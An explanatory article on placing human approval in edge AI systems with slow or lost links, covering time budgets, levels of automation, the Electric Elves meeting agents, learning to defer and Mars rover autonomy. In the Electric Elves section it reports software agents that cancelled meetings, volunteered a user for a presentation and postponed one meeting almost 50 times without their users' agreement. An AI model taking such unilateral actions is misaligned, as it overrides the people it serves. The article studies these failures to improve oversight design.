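# Human oversight of AI that must decide locally: slow links, lost links and where approval belongs

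## What edge AI is, and where a human decision can be placed

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device that acts, rather than in a distant data centre. Examples include the software that steers a driverless taxi, the program in an insulin pump that calculates the next dose, and an X-ray reader on a clinic's own computer. *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI* (Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) defines it a little more narrowly, as machine-learning systems that run on or near devices with limited resources and must stay useful over time while dealing with the physical world.

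*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and to intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law require it. These people need enough understanding to recognise problems and enough control to act on them. Edge AI limits their control in particular, because the supervisor may be hundreds of kilometres away and messages take time and sometimes don't arrive. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which decisions wait for a person, who that person is, and what the machine does if no answer comes.

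### The link and the device

Latency is the delay between sending information and its arrival, and round-trip latency includes the delay in both directions. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. A link can have both low latency and low bandwidth. For example, a five-megabyte image (40 megabits) takes 20 seconds to send at two megabits per second, even if the first bit arrives almost immediately. Intermittent connectivity means that the link comes and goes, such as in a tunnel, behind a hill or during a network outage. A lost link means that the machine and its remote supervisor cannot exchange any messages.

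Running the model on the device takes the data centre out of the path of routine decisions, so a car can still recognise its surroundings when a tunnel cuts its connection. But the device has limits of its own, and Pittorino and Roveri stress that these change over time. The battery drains, a hot processor slows down, the connection drops, and a model that met its deadline an hour ago may now miss it. They argue that risk is concentrated in short episodes, such as low light, motion blur, a drifting sensor or a lost connection, and that average performance figures hide it. Their position paper does not measure this. If they are right, a machine will sometimes be unable to reach a person when human help is most needed.

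Which models can run locally in 2026 depends a good deal on the device. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) covers small devices that people carry. It reviews 108 studies, collected up to July 2026, of navigation aids for blind and low-vision people. Earlier deep-learning aids sent camera images to the cloud, but the current generation runs the model on the phone or wearable itself. The models the survey compares are object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture. Developers shrink them to fit by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits (quantization), cutting connections that contribute little (pruning), or training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one (distillation). The survey still lists multimodal foundation models, the large general models that handle images and text together, under open challenges.

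A car carries far more computing power than a pair of glasses, so none of this establishes what vehicles or drones run. A working prototype is not necessarily a finished product either. Zandi and colleagues cite an earlier review of 75 navigation systems in which none had reached the top three levels of technological readiness. Most developers of edge AI do seem to follow the same practice, though. According to Pittorino and Roveri, they compress and tune the model before deployment and then leave it largely unchanged.

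### The time budget

The time budget is the time between noticing the need for a decision and the moment when events make the decision anyway. An answer from a remote person is useful only if six delays fit inside it:

detect + send + queue + decide + send back + act ≤ time budget

"Detect" covers the machine's processing, from the first sensor reading to a request for help. "Send" is the time the request takes to reach the supervisor, including the time to transmit pictures over the available bandwidth. "Queue" is the wait until a supervisor is free, and "decide" is the time the supervisor takes to read the situation and choose. After the decision travels back to the machine, "act" is the time the brakes, motors or valves need to respond.

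Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) list much the same sources of delay in remote driving: network, processing, human reaction and actuation. They note that network delay varies with location, congestion and weather, and that reaction time varies between operators and situations. When one person serves several machines, the time each machine waits for that person adds to the delay.

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. If, for illustration, each network leg takes 250 milliseconds and the supervisor takes 8 seconds to look, understand and answer, the car covers about 7 metres during the two network legs and about 111 metres while the supervisor responds. Cutting the supervisor's response time to 6 seconds would save about 28 metres, compared with 3.5 metres from doubling the network speed.

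The queue can add more delay than either. If ten cars call the same supervisor at once and each call takes 8 seconds, the last car waits 72 seconds before anyone looks at its request. At an unchanged speed, it would travel a kilometre in that time. The person and the queue therefore usually cause most of the delay, and spending money on a faster network reduces it only slightly. The exceptions are links where the signal has to travel very far, such as a radio link to Mars, and links with so little bandwidth that an image takes longer to arrive than a person takes to judge it.

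No sensible design lets the car roll on for a kilometre. If it brakes to a stop first, the same 8 seconds add some delay, but the car travels no further while it waits. The budget therefore depends partly on what the machine does while waiting. A good fallback action, meaning what the machine does by itself when no human answer arrives, gives a person more time to help. Stopping gives plenty of time in a quiet street and much less on a railway crossing, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop at all. How long the machine should wait before it falls back is a separate calculation, which weighs the drawbacks of delay against the value of the answer.

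A machine that doesn't detect that it is in difficulty sends no request for help, however quickly others could respond. Pittorino and Roveri describe this failure in devices that switch from a model that needs little compute to one that needs more when an input looks hard. Once conditions drift, the uncertainty score that should trigger the switch can become unreliable, and the device then misses the hard cases. A request for human help that relies on the same sort of score would presumably have the same problem.

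### Move and wait

Engineers faced the delay problem long before machine learning. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how delay lengthens the time a person takes to do a simple task with a remote mechanical arm. In some circumstances, they could predict how long the task would take with a delay from measurements made without one.

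In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) studied complex tasks as well as simple ones. Without being told to, most operators made a movement, stopped, and waited to see the result before making the next one, a strategy Ferrell called "move-and-wait". With this strategy, the completion time depends on how long a sequence of movements the operator can make "open loop", that is, without seeing the result. Longer sequences mean fewer pauses, each lasting about one round trip. As an illustration, a job that takes 20 seconds without delay and needs ten pauses will take about 50 seconds over a link with a three-second round trip.

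Move-and-wait gives the operator control but takes longer. That is acceptable on a laboratory bench, where the block stays still while the operator waits, but a pedestrian keeps moving. The strategy carries over to edge AI only where the surroundings hold still, or where the machine can put itself in a state where waiting is harmless.

In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a later review of research needs for space, Sheridan recalls that the problem was vivid on an actual lunar mission, that of the Surveyor spacecraft. He describes two ways to lessen it. A predictor display immediately draws the arm's expected motion over the delayed video, so the operator can commit to a longer movement and pause less often to wait for feedback. In supervisory control, the more radical remedy, the person sends goals, constraints and contingency plans to a computer at the remote site, which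 carries them out using its own sensors. For example, a supervisor might order an arm to unscrew a nut. The arm then turns the nut, pulls, measures the resistance and turns again until the nut comes free, without messaging the supervisor in between.

Sheridan adds that supervisory control helps even without a communication delay, when a robot arm must react faster than a distant person could to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object. He also notes that one control station can supervise many such robots. This saves staff, but it creates a queue when several robots need the supervisor at once.

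### Approval and veto

If a remote computer makes some of the decisions, someone has to choose which ones. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the remote control of underwater vehicles that search, recover objects and handle equipment, with special attention to people supervising partly autonomous systems. The report is best known for its scale of ten levels of automation, which runs from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything without consulting anyone.

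The middle of the scale matters most for slow links. At level five, the computer proposes an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves", as Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens worded it in 2000. At level six, the computer announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the person stops it within a limited time, the veto window.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that levels five and six differ in kind, though they are adjacent on the scale. At level five, a human is in the loop, and the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. At level six, a human is on the loop, and the process produces a decision by default, which the person can prevent, change or override. They compare the approving person to a gate and the vetoing person to a switch. The two designs can be told apart by whether the process would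 still produce a decision if the person were absent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" more loosely, for anyone who gives feedback, validates outputs, makes decisions or labels data, and traces the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The narrower definition is more useful for machines on unreliable links, because readers can use it to predict what happens when a link is lost. A lost link blocks the decision if a person is in the loop, but if the person is on the loop, the machine carries on without their correction.

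An approval point is a step at which the machine may not go on until a person has agreed. Waiting for approval is not safe in itself, because blocking one decision always leaves the machine doing something else. A car that needs approval for a lane change, for example, stays in its lane, at speed, behind whatever made the lane change necessary. A designer who chooses an approval point therefore also has to choose the fallback action.

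A single vehicle can contain all of these arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to correct. A person can still set the trigger distance or sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand. Whether a human is in the loop therefore differs from decision to decision, so it makes little sense to ask this about the car as a whole.

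Baum and Laux also distinguish a person's causal position from the quality of the oversight. Someone who must click "approve" every time is in the loop, but provides no oversight if they click automatically. Someone who watches and rightly leaves the machine alone changes no outcome, but would have stopped a bad one. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for a role on the loop, held by a person with the preparation and the means to intervene. Everyday usage is broader and surely counts a careful approver as an overseer too, but the warning about unthinking approvals applies under both definitions.

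### Five places for the decision

A human decision can come before the task, during it (remotely or on site), within a veto window, or afterwards. Each option has different requirements for the link.

| Where the decision sits | What it needs from the link | What a lost link does |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | A connection before the task starts, and another to change the limits | Nothing, until the permission runs out |
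| Request to a remote supervisor | A two-way connection at the moment of need, with enough bandwidth to show the scene | No answer comes and the fallback action takes over |
| Local operator | Nothing over distance; only working controls on the machine | Nothing, as long as the person is present |
| Veto window | A two-way connection for the whole window | The action goes ahead uncorrected, unless the machine first confirms that its notice arrived |
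| Later review | Some connection eventually, and storage for the logs until then | The review comes late |

Advance approval is permission that a person gives before the action, or before the link fails, within stated limits of task, place and time. Baum and Laux call the matching kind of oversight "anticipatory". The overseer judges whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, rather than whether a particular decision was acceptable. Baum and Laux add that people must be able to inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits. A limit that nobody can revisit is part of the design, and they do not count it as oversight. The weakness of advance approval is that it covers only what somebody foresaw. It can also look like closer control than it is. If a drone needs authorisation to take off, a person is in the loop for the flight as a whole, but not for a swerve ten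 minutes later.

A request to a remote supervisor brings in a person who knows the situation, or at least the part of it that the cameras show, but the decision has to wait for all the delays combined. A less obvious problem is "approval fatigue". Mitchell and colleagues describe how people who use software agents stop looking closely at what they approve after enough prompts. Their evidence comes from office and coding work, but a remote worker who answers a stream of near-identical requests from vehicles is in much the same position. Referring more decisions to a person can therefore reduce the scrutiny each one gets, and it also lengthens the queue.

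The remote supervisor also tends to see the same information the machine uses. If the software overlooks an object and the supervisor's screen shows the software's own labels, the supervisor may miss it too. Baum and Laux argue more generally that an overseer needs a judgement at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny. A local operator, a person on the spot who can see the situation directly and act on the machine, largely has that independence already. The local operator also doesn't depend on either network leg and usually doesn't have to wait in a queue, but may lack practice. Mitchell and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, that the more the automation does, the less skill and awareness the operator keeps for when it fails. Being nearby shortens the total delay only if the operator is paying attention and knows what to do.

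A veto window has to be longer than the outward trip, the queue, the decision and the return trip put together. On the figures assumed for the car, that comes to 8.5 seconds with no queue. With a five-second window, the supervisor's stop command would always arrive too late. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements like this, which create an illusion of control because people are responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Silence is also ambiguous, because the machine receives no response whether the supervisor agrees, has stepped away or can't be reached because the link is lost. Opening the window only after the supervisor's console confirms receipt deals with the lost link, but the machine still can't distinguish a supervisor who agrees from one who is absent.

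Later review is human checking of logged decisions after they have taken effect. It suits intermittent links best, since the logs can wait for a connection. By Baum and Laux's definition, a system that holds its decisions until somebody has checked the batch is not using later review, however slow the process is, because the person can still stop those decisions. In later review, the reviewer can only change future decisions. But Gaube and colleagues point out that people who look at data from days or weeks can find patterns nobody would notice in a single case, such as a model slowly losing accuracy.

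A reviewer's corrections may not reach the machine. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed logged conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. Changes to the interface relieved some of the boredom and isolation, but the tutors still doubted their impact. They had some reason to, since their feedback went into the assistant only once during the study. Eight tutors and a chat program are weak evidence about drones or insulin pumps, but corrections are at least as likely to go unused on a device whose developers froze the model before shipping it. A correction to that model has no effect until somebody sends an update and the device connects to receive it.

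## How long a machine should wait for a person: the Electric Elves experiment

A machine that asks a distant person for a decision needs a rule for when to stop waiting and use its fallback action. If it stops too early, it misses a better decision, and if it waits too long, it uses up the time budget. A research group at the University of Southern California ran into both problems in 2000 with Electric Elves, a project in which software agents managed the group's own meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the project and develops a general method for deciding who should control a decision and for how long.

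The stakes were low, since a wrongly cancelled meeting can usually be rescheduled. But the agents had the same problem as a vehicle on a poor link. The people who knew the answer were often out of reach, and an agent that got no reply couldn't tell whether anyone had seen its question.

### Meetings and a five-minute timeout

Each member of the group had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. It could postpone the meeting, cancel it, or announce whether the user would attend. It tracked some users through a GPS device attached to a handheld computer, and it could ask users questions on a workstation, the handheld or a mobile phone. Users could usually predict better than Friday whether they would be on time, but questions interrupted them, and a late answer left their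 colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past choices by building two decision trees, which are branching sets of rules. One tree picked an action, and the other determined whether Friday should take it alone or ask the user. When Friday asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues turned up for meetings and wasted their time because the missing person's agent had sent them no word. The developers then added a timeout, so Friday acted alone if it got no reply within five minutes.

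This helped, but once the system ran around the clock it made some serious errors. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when a timeout forced it to choose. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a timeout. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, following a learned rule that didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

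The timeout limited how long Friday waited but did not improve the decision that followed. After five minutes without a reply, Friday usually had little more information about its user's plans than when it sent the question, and it then had to act on that information.

### Planning who decides, and until when

As a remedy, Scerri and colleagues propose a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets out who holds the decision and until when. The simplest strategies have one step: the machine decides alone, or it asks a person and waits indefinitely. The five-minute timeout has two steps. In a longer strategy, the machine might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, keep waiting for the answer, and only then decide alone. It can also pass the decision to another person if the first doesn't reply.

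Postponing the meeting annoys the other participants, but it gives the user longer to answer before waiting does much harm. A car that slows down or pulls over while it waits for a remote supervisor gains time in much the same way.

To compare strategies, a designer needs to estimate how soon the person is likely to answer, how good each decider's choice would be, and what waiting costs. For the strategy "ask until time T, then decide alone", the expected utility is:

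EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_person(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_machine(T) − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time t, and W(t) is the total loss from waiting until then. Q is the expected quality of a decision, which reflects both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. For each moment before T, the integral weights the quality of the person's decision, minus the loss from waiting, by the chance of an answer at that moment. S(T) is the probability that no answer has come by time T, in which case the machine decides for itself and the loss from the whole wait is still subtracted. The designer picks the T that gives the highest total, and adds another term for each further step in a longer strategy.

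In this model, an action that gains time carries a fixed penalty and sets the waiting clock back. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes at its start time, the next minute of waiting adds only the penalty that a minute added 15 minutes earlier. This helps only when each minute of waiting adds a larger penalty than the last, as it does when people are sitting in a room getting impatient. In Scerri and colleagues' example, gaining time helps most when the user's chance of answering is moderate, because someone who almost never answers won't use the extra time and someone who answers at once doesn't need it.

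They estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld, and two days when the question was whether to give a research presentation. With waiting costs that rose exponentially, they calculated these utilities for two of the situations they considered:

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide alone | Ask, postpone, then decide alone |
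|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative number comes from the exponential cost curve, so only its sign means much. In the rest of the table, asking is worth a lot when the user is at their desk. When the user is away and many people are waiting, asking adds nothing, and postponing the meeting makes matters worse.

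### Results of the redesign

The developers replaced the decision trees with a Markov decision process. This method lists the situations an agent can be in, the probability of moving from one to another and the reward or penalty for each step, then calculates the best action in every situation. For each meeting, Friday's version had 2,800 situations, which combined features such as the user's location and the time left. Each postponement now carried a penalty, so Friday chose one long delay over many short ones, and the developers ruled out a fourth postponement. A mistaken cancellation carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling.

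Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. The agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the serious errors of the old one. Its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

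This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The developers studied their own research group and report no side-by-side trial of the two versions. Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Some felt they had less privacy because the agents posted their locations on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, lists privacy and social norms among its main lessons, alongside the question of when an agent should act alone.

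A fixed rule can still be the right one. The agents also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings. Conditions hardly changed from one auction to the next, so the developers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that carried out a fixed strategy. The auctions ran for days, and when the developers replayed the logs, the short program closed them within a few hours of when the full method had. A fixed timeout may therefore work well on a clinic computer that always faces the same kind of question, but a car that moves between quiet streets and railway crossings would need to change its timeout as it goes.

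To check that longer strategies were useful outside their office, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible deciders. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. It was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable decider and leave it there when waiting did very little harm. When the harm grew quickly, the best strategy was for the machine to give that decider a brief chance to respond and then act.

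### Silence as evidence of a lost link

Scerri and colleagues also derive conditions under which a machine should wait indefinitely for an answer. Asking must have been the right choice, each further second of waiting must do the same amount of harm, and a person who hasn't answered yet must be as likely to answer in the next second as in any other. The machine should then keep waiting because the time already spent can't be recovered, and the expected benefit and harm of waiting longer are the same as when it first asked.

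A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an unreliable link changes this. The person's decision is worth 0.1 more than the machine's. If the person is reachable, answers arrive at a rate of 0.05 per second, so the average wait is 20 seconds. Each second of waiting subtracts 0.002 of value.

If the link is certainly up, waiting another second has an expected gain of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is more than the 0.002 lost by waiting. The expected gain is the same however long the machine has already waited, so it should keep waiting.

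Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the link was already down when the machine sent its request, that it will stay down, and that the machine can't check. Silence is certain if the link is down and increasingly unlikely if it is up, so every silent second makes an outage more probable. The chance that a reachable person still hasn't answered after t seconds is e^(−0.05t). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the link is up after t seconds of silence is:

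P(up) = 0.9 e^(−0.05t) / (0.9 e^(−0.05t) + 0.1)

The expected gain from another second is now only 0.005 × P(up). It equals the cost of 0.002 when P(up) = 0.4, which is the same as odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3. The odds began at 0.9 to 0.1, or 9, and shrink by the factor e^(−0.05t), so the machine should stop when:

9 e^(−0.05t) = 2/3

e^(0.05t) = 13.5

t = ln(13.5) / 0.05 ≈ 52 seconds

| Seconds of silence | Probability that the link is up | Expected gain from one more second | Cost of one more second |
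|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 77% | 0.0038 | 0.002 |
| 40 | 55% | 0.0027 | 0.002 |
| 52 | 40% | 0.0020 | 0.002 |
| 60 | 31% | 0.0015 | 0.002 |

The gain from waiting only falls, so once it is smaller than the loss, there is no reason to wait longer. About one request in six reaches the 52-second limit, and in 40% of those cases the link is fine and the person is just slow.

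With the same numbers in the expected-utility formula, asking and giving up after 52 seconds is worth about 0.04 more than deciding alone. Asking and giving up after five minutes is slightly worse than never asking, because in one case in ten the machine loses utility by waiting five minutes and gets no answer.

Cutting the chance of an outage from 10% to 1% raises the longest sensible wait only from 52 seconds to 100. If the car first pulls over, and each second of waiting then does a tenth as much harm, the limit is about 108 seconds even with a 10% chance of an outage. If the machine can exchange short test messages with the supervisor's console, it doesn't have to infer an outage from silence.

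### Learning to defer

The Electric Elves developers themselves estimated how good the agents and the users were at each decision. In machine learning, a system trained by "learning to defer" instead works out from data which cases it should handle and which it should pass to an expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to *Predict Responsibly* (Madras and colleagues, 2017) and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). Mozannar and Sontag wanted the model to adapt to its particular expert, so that the pair would do better than either alone. A model that is weak where its expert is strong can defer those cases and concentrate on the others.

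The basic rule is to ask the expert when the expected reduction in error outweighs the penalty for asking. The early methods learned this rule from a fixed set of labelled examples. They did not model time, and they assumed the expert would always answer. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) criticises a related habit in research on human–AI collaboration, assigning a fixed penalty to each use of human help. A real team works at a limited speed, so the true penalty for asking is a delay that depends on how busy the team already is.

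Saketos and colleagues build this delay into the rule. In their setup, a language model answers a stream of questions and can send any of them to a queue of experts. It should defer a question if the expected penalty for its own error is greater than the combined penalty for the review and the extra congestion the question will cause. As the queue grows, the model should therefore defer less and keep more of its doubtful answers. In their main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each queued question, and the experts had a 35% chance of completing a review in any round. With those figures, their formula implies that the best policy never defers a question that the model has more than about a 69% chance of getting right, even when the queue is empty. If reviews were immediate, that limit would be 75%.

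The machine also has to learn how reliable it is, but it finds out whether an answer was right only if it defers the question and experts review it. If it overestimates its accuracy early on, it stops deferring and never receives the corrections that would show its mistake. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts with a pessimistic estimate of its own accuracy and relaxes it as reviews come back. They tested it on mathematical and medical questions, using the agreement among 20 generated answers as the confidence signal. On the medical questions this signal was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated agreement as a reliable measure of accuracy had an excess loss, relative to the ideal policy, 20 to 65 times that of the best learning algorithm.

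That result matters for any device that asks for help only when its confidence is low, but the experiment's conditions were easier than those in the field, because the experts were always right and eventually got to every question. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, with simulated experts who come and go and whose accuracy can drift from perfect to random guessing. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) also lets availability change, adds a penalty for each consultation, and studies systems that can correct an expert's answer before using it. In its model, though, the system knows who is available before it chooses, while a machine on an unreliable link may find out only when nobody replies.

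Requests for review can also arrive faster than people can handle them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) studies a model that refers a case to a reviewer whenever it can't settle on exactly one answer. If 100 cases arrive per hour, the model refers 20% of them, and two reviewers handle eight each, the backlog grows by four cases an hour. The paper proposes raising the model's permitted error rate until the reviewers can keep up with the referrals. This keeps the queue stable, but more errors then go through without a person seeing them, so the safety margin depends on the number of reviewers. An operator that does this should at least disclose it.

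*Queue & AI* (2026) models teams that check AI-generated work and shows that the average wait can rise even as the average human time per task falls. Most checks are quick, but errors that slip through come back as long repair jobs, which delay everything behind them in the queue. The average handling time is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine with a short time budget will get an answer in time.

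### Where the waiting rule breaks down

The 52-second answer depends on the numbers used to calculate it, and the harm done by each second of waiting is usually the hardest to know. If that harm were 0.004 per second in the example instead of 0.002, the machine should stop waiting after 16 seconds. At 0.001, it should wait 72 seconds. Scerri and colleagues varied the weights in their own system and found that small changes around their chosen values made little difference to Friday's behaviour. Elsewhere in the range, small changes made a large difference, especially in the value placed on holding a meeting without the user. They could also watch the results and adjust the weights, and mistakes would only annoy a few colleagues. Nobody can use the same trial and error to decide how much weight to give to blocking an ambulance.

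Correlated outages are a more serious problem. The example treats the 10% chance of an outage as unrelated to the reason for asking, but a storm can disable the sensors and cut the link at the same time. If half of all difficult moments coincide with an outage, the machine in the example should give up after 8 seconds, even if the link works 99% of the time overall. A backup supervisor may not help much. Two independent links that each fail 10% of the time fail together only 1% of the time, but two supervisors who depend on the same mobile network become unreachable together. When the network returns, many machines may ask at once, and the answer rate estimated on quiet days will no longer apply. Scerri and colleagues model each decision in isolation, but they note that sending one person many decisions makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely.

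Expected utility may also be a poor guide to irreversible acts, because it lets many small reductions in waiting time outweigh a rare disaster. If the designer has underestimated the disaster, the machine can't undo the harm later. Electric Elves partly addressed this by letting users forbid particular actions or situations, and the agents put these prohibitions ahead of any gain in utility. One user might forbid their agent to move meetings to lunchtime, and another might forbid it to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting.

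If every action in some situation was forbidden, the agent also treated the situation as forbidden and ruled out any earlier step that might lead to it. A car that used this method, with rules against crossing a railway without approval and against standing on the tracks, would stop before the crossing and ask from there. This works only if the designer has foreseen the situation and the machine recognises it in time. A machine that can't safely stop may reach a point where every remaining action is forbidden, so its designers have to decide beforehand which prohibition it may break.

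## Mars rovers: approving the plan before the machine acts

A Mars rover can usually stop mid-drive and stay where it is, so it rarely reaches a point where every remaining action is forbidden. Its operators instead have to deal with a long delay. Mars is between about 55 and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to get there. At the average distance, which NASA puts at 225 million kilometres, the signal takes 12.5 minutes each way, which is too long for operators to drive a rover by joystick.

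Contact is also intermittent. Controllers lose touch with a rover when Mars's rotation turns it away from Earth, as Raymond Francis of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rovers, explained in *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*. Most data travels through orbiters that pass over the rover a few times a day.

Even with a permanent link, the move-and-wait strategy would be very slow. On 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A signal took about 20 minutes each way at the time. Operators approved the whole drive before it began. If they had approved every ten metres separately, about 25 round trips of 40 minutes each would have added nearly 17 hours.

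### One planning cycle

The cycle starts when the rover's latest images and measurements reach Earth. Engineers check the rover's condition, and scientists choose what to examine next. Rover planners then write the commands. For a drive, they mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and outline the areas the rover may or may not enter. After checking the commands in simulation, the team sends them through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas. The rover carries out the commands alone, and the team learns the results when the next data arrives.

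According to Solar Daily, Curiosity, an older rover, follows the same daily routine and may reach new surroundings several hours before it can receive new instructions. Before a weekend, the Perseverance team often plans three Martian days, or sols, at once. Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for an orbiter and from the work people do on the plan, and only a small part comes from the signal's travel time, even at this distance.

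Some steps always get their own planning cycle. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, describe how the rover grinds a flat patch on a rock and then holds two instruments a few centimetres above it. The team always inspects the patch before it approves placing the instruments, because grinding can crack or shift the rock unpredictably.

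The team did remove a different review, in which it spent a full cycle photographing possible rocks and checking whether the arm could reach them safely. New software cut the reach checks from hours to seconds, so the team began to choose a rock and grind it in the same cycle. Without the close-up photographs, the team was less certain where the drill would land. It accepted 87% confidence in the drill's position where an error would only waste effort, but kept the usual 99.7% for checks that protect the hardware. The first six patches made this way caused no problems. That is a small sample, but relaxing the margin only for recoverable mistakes seems sensible.

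### AutoNav and its limits

Perseverance can steer itself between waypoints with software called AutoNav, which uses pairs of images to build a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead and compares possible paths. For each step of about a metre, it estimates everywhere the wheels might end up if they slip. It rejects the path if a wheel could drop too far, a rock could come too close to the rover's belly, or the rover could tilt too steeply. JPL's *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023) shows a drive in July 2023 when the rover planned its way around a 35-centimetre rock and continued to the destination that engineers had set.

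The people on Earth set the limits within which AutoNav works. Verma and colleagues describe these:

| Limit | What happens when the rover reaches it |
|---|---|
| Keep-in and keep-out zones drawn on orbital images | AutoNav looks for another path within the permitted area |
| Planned tilt, at first 16 degrees and later 24 | AutoNav rejects the path |
| Measured tilt of 25 degrees, checked eight times a second | The drive stops |
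| Uncertainty about the rover's own position | The permitted area shrinks, until no path is left and the drive ends |
| Wheel slip, at first 60% | The drive stops |
| Time allowed for driving | The drive ends normally |

The position limit matters on long drives because uncertainty about the rover's position grows as it travels. The rover could then leave its permitted area without detecting it, so AutoNav widens the danger zones to compensate. JPL has since developed a way for the rover to match its panoramas to an orbital map, which brings the uncertainty back down to about one or two metres.

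AutoNav's share of Perseverance's driving depends on what counts as autonomous. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rover used AutoNav to "evaluate" 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year. The previous record was 2.4 kilometres, which the Opportunity rover reached over 14 years. The 2025 paper by Verma and colleagues covers nearly 30 kilometres of driving, 75% of it in the mode that lets the rover steer around hazards. The paper's figure of over 90% for autonomous driving also includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground but didn't use the map to judge whether its path was safe. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) repeats the 90% figure for the 45.22 kilometres driven by October 2026. That figure shouldn't be read as the share of the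 route that people left to the rover.

In March 2024, Perseverance entered ground so rough that AutoNav repeatedly found no acceptable path and stopped. For about two months, human planners sent it only as far as they could see that the ground was safe. The rover averaged 43 metres per driving day, compared with 130 on AutoNav drives. Meanwhile, a team reviewed the settings and found that some were stricter than necessary. The team reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly from 25 to 20 centimetres and raised the planned tilt limit to 20 degrees. In August 2024, the first two drives of a steep climb stopped short, mainly because of the slope. The team then raised the tilt limit again, to 24 degrees, based on thousands of simulated drives.

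This is close to what Baum and Laux mean by anticipatory oversight, since the team revised the limits after seeing how the rover behaved within them. The rover had no authority to relax a limit, even though some of its stops turned out to be overcautious. The mission lost a good deal of distance as a result, but the limits would be of little use if the rover could loosen them whenever it got stuck.

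### AEGIS and the choice of rocks

AutoNav chooses a path to a place that people have picked. A second program, AEGIS, chooses what to examine once the rover arrives. Curiosity and Perseverance carry a laser that vaporises a tiny spot of rock so an instrument can determine its chemical composition from the light. The laser must be aimed precisely, and scientists can't aim it at a rock they haven't seen. When they pick the target themselves, they normally have to wait until the following day for the measurement, as Mars Daily's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap* explains.

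AEGIS finds the outlines of rocks in a camera image, measures features such as size, shape and brightness, and ranks the rocks against a profile scientists have written. It discards targets if aiming at them would point the instrument too near the Sun or risk a collision with the rover's body. According to JPL, a full run takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes on a 133-megahertz processor, and no action by AEGIS on Perseverance has set off the rover's safety protections.

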